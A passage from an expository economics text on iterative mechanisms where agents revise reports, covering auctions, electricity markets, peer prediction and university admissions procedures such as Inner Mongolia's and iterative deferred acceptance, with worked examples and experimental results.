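If a rival with value 1 would bid 0.1, the best bid for a bidder with value 1 is 0.2. If the rival would bid 0.2, the best bid is 0.3, and if the rival would bid 0.3, it is 0.1, which wins only when the rival's value is 0. In the equilibrium, bidders with value 1 bid 0.3 with probability 6/13 (about 46%). Heymann shows that under fictitious play, the record of bids moves away from this equilibrium and towards a cycle. On that cycle, the share of 0.3 bids swings between 29% and 71%. Each loop ends at a round number about six times the one at which it began, so a loop that starts in round 100 ends around round 600. A designer who stopped the process once the changes became very small would wrongly conclude that it had settled.

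Changing the auction's rule for tied bids solves the problem. Heymann proves that if a tie gives both bidders nothing, and both bid less than their own values, fictitious play converges to an equilibrium of the changed auction. In many settings, this equilibrium is close to one of the original auction when the permitted bids are close together.

A designer who runs the same auction repeatedly may not need the reports to settle. In the mechanism in Lucier's *Beyond Equilibria* (2009), several objects are for sale in every round, and one randomly selected bidder replaces her reported values with a best reply. With m objects, the average total value over enough rounds is, with high probability, at least the best possible total divided by a constant times √m, whether or not the reports ever settle. Lucier assumes that bidders avoid reports that are clearly worse than others they could easily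 find. The mechanism also uses a different allocation rule with a very small probability, which gives otherwise indifferent bidders a reason to prefer one report over another. Lucier expects the results also to hold when bidders' values change slowly compared with how often the auction takes place.

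## Whether the process stops at the true types

Agents may stop changing their reports while some of those reports are still false. A designer who acts on the final reports therefore needs to know whether the truthful profile is stable, whether false profiles are stable too, and whether an agent can gain by steering the process with reports that are not best replies.

### Stable lies in a second-price auction

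In a second-price auction for an object worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Ben, the truthful profile (10, 6) is stable because truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The profile (0, 20) is also stable, because Ben gets the object for nothing and Ann would have to pay 20 to win it. Both reports in that profile are false, and the object goes to the person who values it less.

Many other profiles have the same fault. Whenever Ben reports at least 10 and Ann reports at most 6, the profile is stable and Ben wins. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, plot all the stable profiles for this auction and find a large "bad" area next to the good one.

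The outcome of best-reply revision from (0, 20) depends on how the bidders choose between equally good reports. If they keep their current reports when indifferent, the process stays at (0, 20). If they report the truth whenever it is among their best replies, as it always is here, the process reaches (10, 6) once each of them has moved, in either order or at the same time. Only the second rule lets the designer learn the true values from the final reports.

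### Rules without bad stable profiles

A designer usually can't control what indifferent agents do, so Saijo and colleagues look for decision rules that don't depend on it. A mechanism securely implements a rule if, for all possible types, agents have dominant strategies that lead to the outcome the rule prescribes, and every Nash equilibrium also leads to that outcome. If best-reply revision stops in such a mechanism, it stops at that outcome, although the final reports may be false.

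Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule has this property exactly when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under it and it satisfies the rectangular property. The rectangular property requires false reports to lead to the same outcome as the true types whenever each agent would do equally well by switching alone to the truth.

This is enough because, in a stable profile of false reports, no agent can gain by switching to the truth, and none can lose by it, since truth is dominant. Every agent is therefore indifferent, and the rectangular property makes the outcome right. The second-price auction fails this test when Ann values the object at 10 and Ben at 6, but they report 0 and 20. Ann gets nothing whether she reports 0 or 10, and Ben gets the object for free whether he reports 20 or 6, but if both switch to the truth, Ann wins.

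If some mechanism securely implements a rule, the direct mechanism does too. The ordinary revelation principle doesn't guarantee this. For such a rule, even if the designer doesn't know what the agents believe about one another, every Bayesian equilibrium of the direct mechanism gives the outcome the rule prescribes for all types that the agents jointly consider possible.

Few rules are secure when the decision is yes or no. The bridge from the first section costs 15 and is worth 10 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 2 to Cy. Suppose the council uses pivot payments, Ann and Ben both report 0, and Cy reports 2. If Ann alone switches to 10, the total is 12 and the council still doesn't build. She could get the bridge built by reporting at least 13, but she would then pay 13. Ben would also have to pay 13, and Cy would have to pay 15. Nobody gains by changing their report, so the residents miss a net gain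 of 3. Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule that always makes the efficient yes-or-no decision can't be secure, whatever payments it uses, even if the designer can run a deficit.

Voting without payments does worse still. Suppose three people who share an office set the thermostat to the median of their reports, which makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. If all three want 22 degrees but report 18, the median is 18, and none of them can change it alone. When each person has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it, the only secure rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent always gets the level she likes best among those the rule allows.

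Payments and a finely adjustable decision together make secure rules possible. Suppose the three office workers each lose the square of the distance between the temperature and their favourite. The efficient temperature is the average of the favourites, and with Groves payments each worker wants to minimise the group's total loss. Any change in her report moves the average, so the true report is her only best one. Whatever the starting reports, the process reaches the true types once everyone has had a turn.

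The details of the payments can still matter. Saijo and colleagues consider dividing a cake among agents who value extra cake less the more they have. If it is never efficient to give one agent the whole cake, Groves payments are secure provided that each agent's hᵢ, the part her own report can't affect, is a constant. If giving everything to one agent can be efficient, there are bad stable profiles in which one agent exaggerates and gets the whole cake while the others report tiny values and get none.

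### When it pays to steer the process

Even if a game has only one stable profile, agents who follow their best replies may not reach it. Arnosti gives an example of a game in which Ann reports A or B and Ben reports C or D. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: B | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

B is better for Ann than A whatever Ben reports. Ben's best reply to B is D, so the process ends at (B, D), the only stable profile, and Ann gets 1. But if she keeps reporting A, Ben's best reply is C, and she gets 2. So B, her dominant report in a single round, is no longer her best choice when Ben reacts to what she reports.

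Nisan, Schapira, Valiant and Zohar identify games in which this can't happen. Repeated deletion of never-best replies must reduce the game to a single profile, and the game must have a clear outcome. A clear outcome means that for every agent there is an order of deletions such that, when the agent's own reports first come up for deletion, no remaining profile gives that agent more than the final profile does. The order can differ from agent to agent.

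Arnosti's game fails the condition for Ann. Each of Ben's reports is a best reply to some report of Ann's, so the first deletion has to be Ann's A. All four profiles are still left at that point, and (B, C) would give her 3, while the final profile, (B, D), gives her 1. The condition holds for Ben, because only (B, C) and (B, D) remain after A is deleted, and he prefers (B, D). If (B, D) gave Ann 4 instead of 1, the condition would hold for her too, and she would lose by sticking to A.

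The condition works because an agent can't prevent the deletions that come before her own. If the other agents keep giving best replies, they end up using only the reports that survive those deletions, whatever she does. From then on, no report can give her a higher payoff than the final profile does.

In the second-price auction, the condition holds if both bidders report the truth when indifferent. For Ann, one can first delete all of Ben's reports except 6. The most she can then get is 4, which she gets at (10, 6). For Ben, deleting all of Ann's reports except 10 leaves him a payoff of at most 0.

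Under a different tie-breaking rule, Ben could manipulate the process. Suppose Ann reports 0 whenever she can't profit by winning. Ben reports 20, which would cost him 4 if the process stopped there. Ann then drops to 0, and Ben gets the object for free.

Arnosti's slides also apply the condition to congestion on the internet. Suppose three senders share a link that can carry 9 units and divides its capacity equally among senders who want more than their share. Each sender can get at least 3, so trying to send less is never a best reply for anyone with that much to send. To find what one sender, Ann, gets, we first delete the other two senders' rates below 3. Each of them then takes at least 3, so Ann can get at most 3, which is what she gets in the end.

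The first-price auction from the previous section shows what can go wrong without a clear outcome. The object is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben, and if they report their true values when indifferent, the process always reaches (8, 8), where Ann gains 2. But Ben's low reports have not yet been deleted when Ann's are first considered for deletion, and against them she could gain as much as 9. She can get this gain if the auction has a known deadline and the last turn is hers. She drops her report to 0 on her previous turn, Ben lowers his to 1 to win cheaply, and she matches him just before the auction closes, so she pays 1 instead of 8.

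Ferraioli and Penna show that, in some games with a clear outcome, one agent's occasional errors can also make it profitable for another to depart from best replies on purpose. Following the process stays optimal if the final profile gives each agent a sufficiently higher payoff than the alternatives, and the required margin can be smaller when errors are rarer.

Some procedures avoid steering without ever looking for a stable profile. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which the designer draws two agents at random in each round and lets them bargain, with the previous round's decision as the fallback. If the options lie along a line and each agent wants the result close to a favourite point, bargaining yields the median of the two favourites and the fallback, so the designer can simply ask for the favourites. Suppose Ann's favourite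 is 16, Ben's is 24 and the fallback is 20. The result is 20, even if Ann claims 10. If she claims 22, the result moves to 22, further from her favourite, and later rounds can't turn this into an advantage.

Fain and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is an equilibrium from every point in the process onwards when the options lie on a line, a grid or a similar structure. The designer stops the process after a fixed number of rounds. At most nine rounds are needed to bring the agents' expected total distance from the decision within 22% of the lowest possible, however many agents there are.

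### Truthful outcomes from false reports

In the generalized second-price auction, which search engines use to sell advertising, the final reports can be false and still produce the outcome that truthful reports would produce in a pivot mechanism. Each advertiser reports a value per click. The advertiser with the highest report gets the top position on the page, the second-highest gets the next position, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the amount reported by the advertiser ranked just below.

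Despite its name, the generalized second-price auction doesn't make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 80. A click is worth 10 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 2 to Cy. If all three report truthfully, Ann pays 6 a click and gains 100 × (10 − 6) = 400 a day. If she reported 5 instead, she would drop to the second position, pay 2 a click and gain 80 × (10 − 2) = 640.

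In *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions*, Cary, Das and colleagues (2007) study advertisers who revise their reports between auctions. An advertiser usually has a range of best replies, because any report between two neighbouring ones wins the same position at the same price. They focus on balanced bidding, a rule for choosing within this range. The advertiser picks the position that would gain her the most at current prices. She then reports the amount at which she would be equally happy to take that position at its current price or to move up one position and pay her own report for each click. This raises the price for the advertiser above her as far as possible without leaving her worse off if that rival drops just below her.

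In the example, Cy can't win a position at a profit and reports 2. Ben aims for the second position, which gains him 80 × (6 − 2) = 320, and reports 2.8, because 100 × (6 − 2.8) is also 320. Ann aims for the top position. No position is above it, so by convention she reports 6.4, the midpoint between her value and the price. None of the three then wants to change their report.

| | Value of a click | Final report | Clicks | Total payment |
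|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6.4 | 100 | 280 |
| Ben | 6 | 2.8 | 80 | 160 |
| Cy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The payments are those of the pivot mechanism, also called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Without Ann, Ben would move up and gain 20 clicks worth 120, and Cy would get 80 clicks worth 160, so Ann pays 280. Without Ben, Cy would get the second position, so Ben pays 160. The allocation and payments are right, but a designer who took the final reports for true values would put Ann's value at 6.4 instead of 10.

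Balanced bidding has only this one fixed point, but whether the advertisers reach it can depend on the order in which they revise their reports. Cary and colleagues prove that with two positions they always reach it. With three, they may cycle if they all revise at once. In one example, four advertisers have values of 161, 160, 159 and 100. The first three initially aim for the lowest position, which makes the top one look cheap. They then all aim for the top, which makes it too expensive, and they return to their earlier reports.

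The process can also fail to settle when advertisers revise their bids in a fixed rotation, but it settles with probability 1 if one randomly chosen advertiser revises at a time. It also settles when all advertisers revise at once, provided they may aim only for their current position or a lower one. *Convergence of Position Auctions under Myopic Best-Response Dynamics* (Cary, Das and colleagues, 2014) extends the convergence result to cases where the number of clicks depends on how consumers search through the advertisements.

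Nisan, Schapira and colleagues (2011), in *Best-Response Auctions*, prove that repeatedly revising bids to best replies leads to the VCG outcome in generalized second-price auctions and in auctions of several items to bidders who each want only one. In both cases, no bidder can gain by deviating from best replies if all the others give them.

The link to VCG explains why an advertiser can't gain by imitating the replies of someone with a different value. She would get what the VCG mechanism gives that other type, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in VCG. If Ann behaved as though a click were worth 4 to her, she would end up in the second position and gain 640 instead of 720. The theorem also covers replies that aren't consistent with any value, which the link to VCG doesn't explain.

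A process with good incentives can still be slow. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, Dütting and Kesselheim study bidders who compete for several items in simultaneous second-price auctions. When these bidders revise their bids by best reply, the process may take exponentially long to settle.

### Speed against incentives

Many procedures for sharing electricity or network capacity adjust a price until the reported demands add up to the supply. A user who affects the price can gain by understating her demand. Suppose Ann and Ben share 12 units, and each values one more unit at 12 minus the amount they hold. If both are honest, the price settles at 6 and each gets 6 units. Ann values hers at 54 and pays 36, so her payoff is 18. If Ben stays honest but Ann answers every price as though the 12 in her formula were 10, the price settles at 5. She gets 5 units,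 which she values at 47.5, and pays 25, so her payoff rises to 22.5.

*Network Utility Maximization based on Incentive Mechanism for Truthful Reporting of Local Information* (Gao, Zhao and Shen, 2019) proves that such prices guarantee honest reports only in two extreme cases, when the resource is in oversupply or when the price is too high for the user to buy anything.

*Iterative Mechanisms for Electricity Markets* (Pu and Garcia, 2016) replaces the common price with Groves payments for each small adjustment. The market operator starts from a tentative schedule of production and consumption. In each round, every generator reports what one more unit would cost it at its current output, and every buyer reports what one more unit would be worth. The operator calculates the best schedule at those rates and moves part of the way towards it. Each participant then receives or pays the change in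 everyone else's surplus, calculated from the reported rates.

For a tiny adjustment, this gives each participant the same goal as the operator. For a larger one, the rates themselves change along the way, and the payment misses that change. The error grows with the square of the step. Pu and Garcia prove that no participant can gain more than

δ = ½LDM

by misreporting, whatever costs and values the others claim. L measures how fast marginal costs and values can change, D is the width of the range of possible schedules, and M is the sum of the squares of all the step sizes. Truth is therefore approximately dominant, and the approximation improves as the steps shrink.

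Smaller steps make the process slower. If the operator moves ½ of the way in the first round, then ⅓, ¼ and so on, M is about 0.64. Halving every step cuts both M and the possible gain from lying to a quarter. But if the target schedule stayed the same, covering 99% of the distance to it would take about 12,700 rounds instead of 99. Pu and Garcia suggest a smoother adjustment rule that may ease the trade-off, but the operator would need to know the limits on how fast costs and values change.

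The guarantee also relies on two restrictions. The operator tells participants only about their own adjustments and payments, which makes collusion harder. Each participant's reports must also be consistent with a single cost or value function. For example, the operator assumes that marginal costs rise with output, so it would remove a generator that reported a cost of 30 for one more unit at an output of 100 and later reported 25 at an output of 120.

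Generators that can only estimate their costs would break this second restriction unintentionally. Pu and Garcia drop the restriction for these generators, and truthful reporting is then only approximately a Nash equilibrium.

### Agents who learn what pays

Agents may also revise how they report by repeating what has paid well, without working out best replies. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies this when nobody can check the reports, as when two people label the same series of images. Each gets a new private signal, 0 or 1, for every image. Honest reports keep changing with the signals, but each agent may settle on one of four ways of reporting: telling the truth, reporting the opposite, always reporting 1, or always reporting 0.

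The mechanism pays an agent 1 if her report matches the other agent's report on the same image, and takes away 1 if it matches the other's report on the previous image. Suppose both agents' signals are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, and each kind of mismatch has probability 0.1. Two honest agents agree on the same image 80% of the time and across different images 50% of the time, so each earns 0.3 a round on average. An agent who always reports 1 earns 0 on average. If only one agent reports the opposite of her signal, each loses 0.3 on average, but if both do, each again earns 0.3.

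Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, either both agents settle on the truth or both settle on the opposite. The mechanism can't tell these apart, because the pattern of agreement is the same. A designer who knows which signal is more common could. The proof needs several assumptions:

- There are two agents and two possible signals.
- Each pair of signals comes from the same distribution, independently of the other pairs, and every combination is possible.
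- Each matching combination is more likely than each mismatch.
- Each agent's choices depend only on the total reward that each way of reporting would have earned so far, and the agent comes to rely on a way that is far enough ahead.

The last condition covers versions of several standard learning algorithms. Under this condition, once truthful reporting has a large lead over other reports for both agents, both choose it more often, which widens the lead.

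A weaker and more common assumption about learning is that agents have no regret, meaning that in the long run no single way of reporting would have earned them more on average. Feng and colleagues show that this assumption isn't enough to ensure truthful reports when a mechanism's payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds. Two agents can agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals and still leaves neither with any regret.

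## Repeated reporting in university admissions

Applicants in several countries can revise their university choices during the admissions process. These systems use no payments, and a student's type is her ranking of the programmes. Economists compare them with deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 and which needs only one report from each student.

### Deferred acceptance

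Suppose three programmes have one place each, and three students want to apply. Each student would accept a place on two of the programmes but would rather have no place than study on the third.

| Student | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | law | history |
| Ben | law | maths |
| Cy | maths | law |

Law ranks the applicants Cy, Ann, Ben. Maths ranks them Ben, Cy, Ann. History would take anyone. The students send their rankings to a central office, which then works through them:

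1. Ann and Ben apply to law, which provisionally keeps Ann and rejects Ben. Cy applies to maths, which keeps him.
2. Ben applies to maths, which prefers him and rejects Cy.
3. Cy applies to law, which prefers him and rejects Ann.
4. Ann applies to history. Nobody loses a place in this step, so all places become final.

The outcome is stable in the matching sense, meaning that nobody has an unacceptable place and no student and programme would both prefer each other to what they have. Stability here describes the outcome, not a profile of reports as in the previous sections. Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always yields a stable outcome, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts.

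Ranking courses honestly is a dominant strategy for each student. Places stay provisional until the end, so Ann does not give up her chance at history by applying to law first. But her application to law sets off a chain of rejections, and one might worry that this could keep her from getting a later choice.

To see why a false ranking can't help, suppose one would get Ann into programme X, while her honest ranking would get her something worse. Now suppose she lists only X. The outcome of the false ranking would be stable, since she has the one programme she lists. The outcome of her honest ranking cut off after X would also be stable, since she has no place and X has rejected her for students it prefers. But a known theorem says that, for given rankings, the same students go without a place in every stable outcome, so these two outcomes can't both be stable.

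Ann's honest report affects the other students. If she listed only history, she would still get it, but Ben would get law and Cy maths, their first choices. Deferred acceptance is therefore bossy, like the second-price auction. This bossiness matters once students can react to one another.

### Choosing one programme at a time

In *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism*, Bó and Hakimov (2022) let the students carry out these steps themselves. In the simplest version, each student without a provisional place picks one programme from a menu of those that would currently accept her. A student who holds a provisional place can't change her choice. The office publishes the provisional results after each round, and the process ends when a round changes nothing. Once a programme drops off a student's menu, it never returns.

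An applicant plays honestly by picking their favourite programme from the menu every time. In the example, this reproduces the four steps above. Menus can also save time. If three programmes that Ben preferred to maths were already full of stronger applicants, he could skip them and save three rounds.

Bó and Hakimov prove that honest play is an ex post equilibrium if the process can run to its end. Whatever choices a student makes, they match those of an honest student with some ranking. If the others are honest, she therefore gets what reporting that ranking would get her in the one-shot procedure, where no ranking gets her a better result than her true one.

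Honest play isn't a dominant strategy for Ann, however, because others may react to her choices. Suppose all three programmes now rank Cy first, Ben second and Ann last, and Ann likes law best and maths second. Cy and Ben both apply to history, and Ben is rejected and then applies to whichever programme Ann holds. If Ann starts with law, Ben takes it and she gets maths, but if she starts with maths, Ben takes that and she gets law.

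Chen, Pereyra and Zhu (2022, last revised August 2026) prove in *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* that when all programmes rank students by the same exam score, honest play needs at most as many rounds as there are students. The reason is the same as for the interns whom all hospitals ranked alike. The process takes that many rounds if all students have the same preferences and each programme has one place. It can take longer when programmes rank students differently, as in the first example, where three students need four rounds.

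A designer with little time can run a fixed number of rounds, ask students to rank everything still open to them, and then complete the process with deferred acceptance. Bó and Hakimov show that honest play remains an equilibrium in this hybrid.

### A day of revisions in Inner Mongolia

The Chinese province of Inner Mongolia has used a less restrictive procedure since 2006, which Chen, Pereyra and Zhu (2025) describe in an earlier version of their paper. Admission to the top tier of universities usually takes one day. Each student applies to one university and ranks up to six programmes within it. She can switch universities at any time, even while holding a provisional place, and only her last choice counts. She sees in real time how she ranks among the university's applicants. Every hour, the system publishes the applicants to all universities and the cut-offs, the lowest scores that would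 currently win a place.

Because students can leave places they hold, cut-offs can fall as well as rise, and a choice made in the morning is not binding. Bó and Hakimov identify two ways to exploit this freedom.

Students can sometimes gain by waiting to apply. In 2010, Brazil let students choose a programme on each of four days, and only the fourth day's choice counted. If Ann, Ben and Cy choose honestly each day, Ann loses law to Cy on the third day. But if she waits until the third day to apply to law, Ben loses his place there and moves to maths on the fourth. Cy then loses maths and has no time left to apply to law, so Ann keeps her place. This can't happen in Inner Mongolia, where all universities use the same exam scores, so a student's application can't set off a chain of rejections that leads back to her.

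Students can also hold a place for someone else. A student with a high score applies to a programme she doesn't want, which pushes its cut-off above the scores of others who would have applied. Just before the deadline she leaves, and a friend with a low score takes the place. A few students can be enough when a programme is small, and the median option in Brazil's January 2016 round had five places. Bó and Hakimov cite a 2014 news report in which Inner Mongolian officials noticed rankings changing two or three minutes before the deadline and concluded that high schools were organising such swaps.

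### When time runs out

Deadlines can do harm even when everyone plays honestly. In an example by Chen and colleagues, four students compete for four programmes with one place each. Ann has the highest score, followed by Ben, Cy and Dee.

| Student | Ranking | Place after two rounds | Place after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | law, maths, history, physics | law | law |
| Ben | law, maths, physics, history | maths | maths |
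| Cy | maths, history, law, physics | none | history |
| Dee | history, physics, law, maths | history | physics |

Ben loses law in the first round and takes maths from Cy in the second. If the process stops there, Cy has no place, even though his second choice, history, has admitted Dee, who has a lower score. Dee gains from the early end. Chen and colleagues prove that when all universities use the same scores, a student can gain from an early end only if someone with a higher score is left without a place.

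With a deadline this short, honest play isn't an equilibrium. Cy would do better to apply to history in the first round. Dee would then move to physics in the second, and everyone would get the same place as after four rounds of honest play. In general, if students know one another's scores and preferences and play their best replies in the last round, the outcome is stable however few rounds there are, because only the last choices count. The harm comes from students who lack this knowledge, including those who keep playing honestly.

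How often this happens is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues linked the hourly records of 27,196 applicants to Inner Mongolia's top tier in 2018. About 49% changed their application in the last hour. About 5.5% ended up without a place even though their scores met the final cut-off of a university they had applied to earlier in the day. If they would have preferred that university to no place, the outcome wasn't stable. The records don't include students' true preferences. They also omit names, so the researchers had to match students from hour to hour by their characteristics. The figures suggest that the deadline did harm, but they don't show whether students ran out of time or guessed badly.

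The province staggers the deadline, so the highest-scoring batch of students finishes first and each later batch gets another hour. In 2018, each batch covered 30 points. A student therefore can't lose a place at the last second to someone from a higher batch, and can hold a place until the final moment only for a friend in the same batch. If each batch contained a single student, the students would pick in turn, which would make honesty obviously dominant. But at one minute each, the 2018 applicants would have needed 19 days.

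The rush remains within each batch, and it most hurts the students at the bottom, whom everyone else in the batch can still displace. Chen and colleagues report that Kang, Song and Chen (2025) compared students on either side of the line between two batches. They found that students with low priority within their batch tend to choose safer universities with more places, and end up among lower-performing classmates. A student just above the line may therefore fare worse than one just below it, who is at the top of the next batch.

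### Honest play in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can know participants' true rankings by paying them according to the place they get. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, ran 20 admission rounds with 288 participants in Berlin. Each group had eight students and eight universities with one place each. A first choice paid 22 euros, and each step down the ranking paid 3 euros less. Participants knew everyone's preferences but only their own grades. A third submitted one ranking, a third applied step by step and learned only whether they had a provisional place, and a third applied the same way but also saw the cut-offs.

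*Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2019) compared the first two versions in Valencia, using groups of four students and four schools. Everyone knew all the students' preferences and all the schools' rankings.

| Experiment | Version | Honest play | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bó and Hakimov | One ranking | 48% | 37% |
| | Step by step | 64% | 60% |
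| | Step by step, with cut-offs | 70% | 65% |
| Klijn and colleagues | One ranking | 47% | 64% |
| | Step by step | 55% | 77% |

Theory predicts the opposite order, since truthful reporting is a dominant strategy only with a single ranking. The gains in Berlin were large and statistically significant. In Valencia, the gain in stable outcomes was significant in only one of the four sets of preferences the researchers used. There is less to gain in small groups, because four schools are easier to rank correctly than eight.

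Researchers can also observe honest play more fully when participants submit a ranking. A student who applies step by step and wins a place at once reveals only her first choice, so the rates in the table aren't strictly comparable. The Berlin result still holds when the researchers check whether each ranking is honest only down to the university the student got.

Most participants who deviated from honest play in the last ten Berlin rounds skipped universities they expected to reject them. In the one-ranking version, dishonest play cost an average of 2.37 euros. Bó and Hakimov attribute the advantage of the step-by-step version to feedback. A student who skips her favourite to be safe and still gets rejected learns this at once, and can go back to her favourite if it hasn't rejected her. Participants who went back to their favourite were more likely to be honest in the next round. The experiment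 didn't vary feedback separately, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that asking for one application at a time lets a student see that swapping two universities affects only which of those two she gets. The paper treats the Berlin result as only partial evidence for this theory, in part because the design combined single choices with feedback.

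Klijn and colleagues also tested the reverse procedure, in which schools make offers and students decide which to hold. Ranking schools honestly is not a dominant strategy there, yet the version in which students answered offers one by one produced the highest share of stable outcomes, 90%, compared with 69% when students submitted a ranking.

### Students who discover their preferences

Germany uses offers of this kind for its competitive university programmes. According to Bó and Hakimov, more than 180,000 students applied through the system in the winter term of 2015/16. Each student first ranks up to 12 programmes. For about a month, programmes then send offers to their best applicants. A student can accept one offer and leave, or hold some or all of them. Rejected offers go to the next applicant. A computer then completes the process using the students' initial rankings. A student who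 accepts early may miss a better offer later, so the outcome may not be stable.

Julien Grenet, Yinghua He and Dorothea Kübler found that students were more likely to accept a programme's offer if it arrived during this month, although these offers didn't come from more desirable universities. If students knew from the start how they ranked the programmes, the timing of an offer shouldn't matter. According to Bó and Hakimov, the three researchers attribute the pattern to students forming their preferences during the process.

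Suppose a student has time to visit only one of two programmes, A and B, and visits the first to make her an offer. Each is worth 8 to her with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so an unvisited programme is worth 6 on average. After the visit, she prefers A with probability ¾ if A's offer came first and ¼ if B's did. Her final ranking depends on the order of the offers, so the designer could not have asked for it at the start as a fixed type. If visits disappointed students more often than not, an early offer would make a student less likely to prefer the programme that made it.

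This makes revised reports harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kovač, Neilson and Raith of admissions in Croatia, where deferred acceptance runs repeatedly before the results become final. It found that applicants who get bad news about their chances tend to switch to more cautious choices. Such an applicant may have looked more closely at the safer programme and come to like it, or she may be skipping her favourite, as participants in Berlin did. Application records alone don't show which explanation is right. An experiment can separate them because the payments fix participants' preferences, but this also leaves participants with no preferences to discover.
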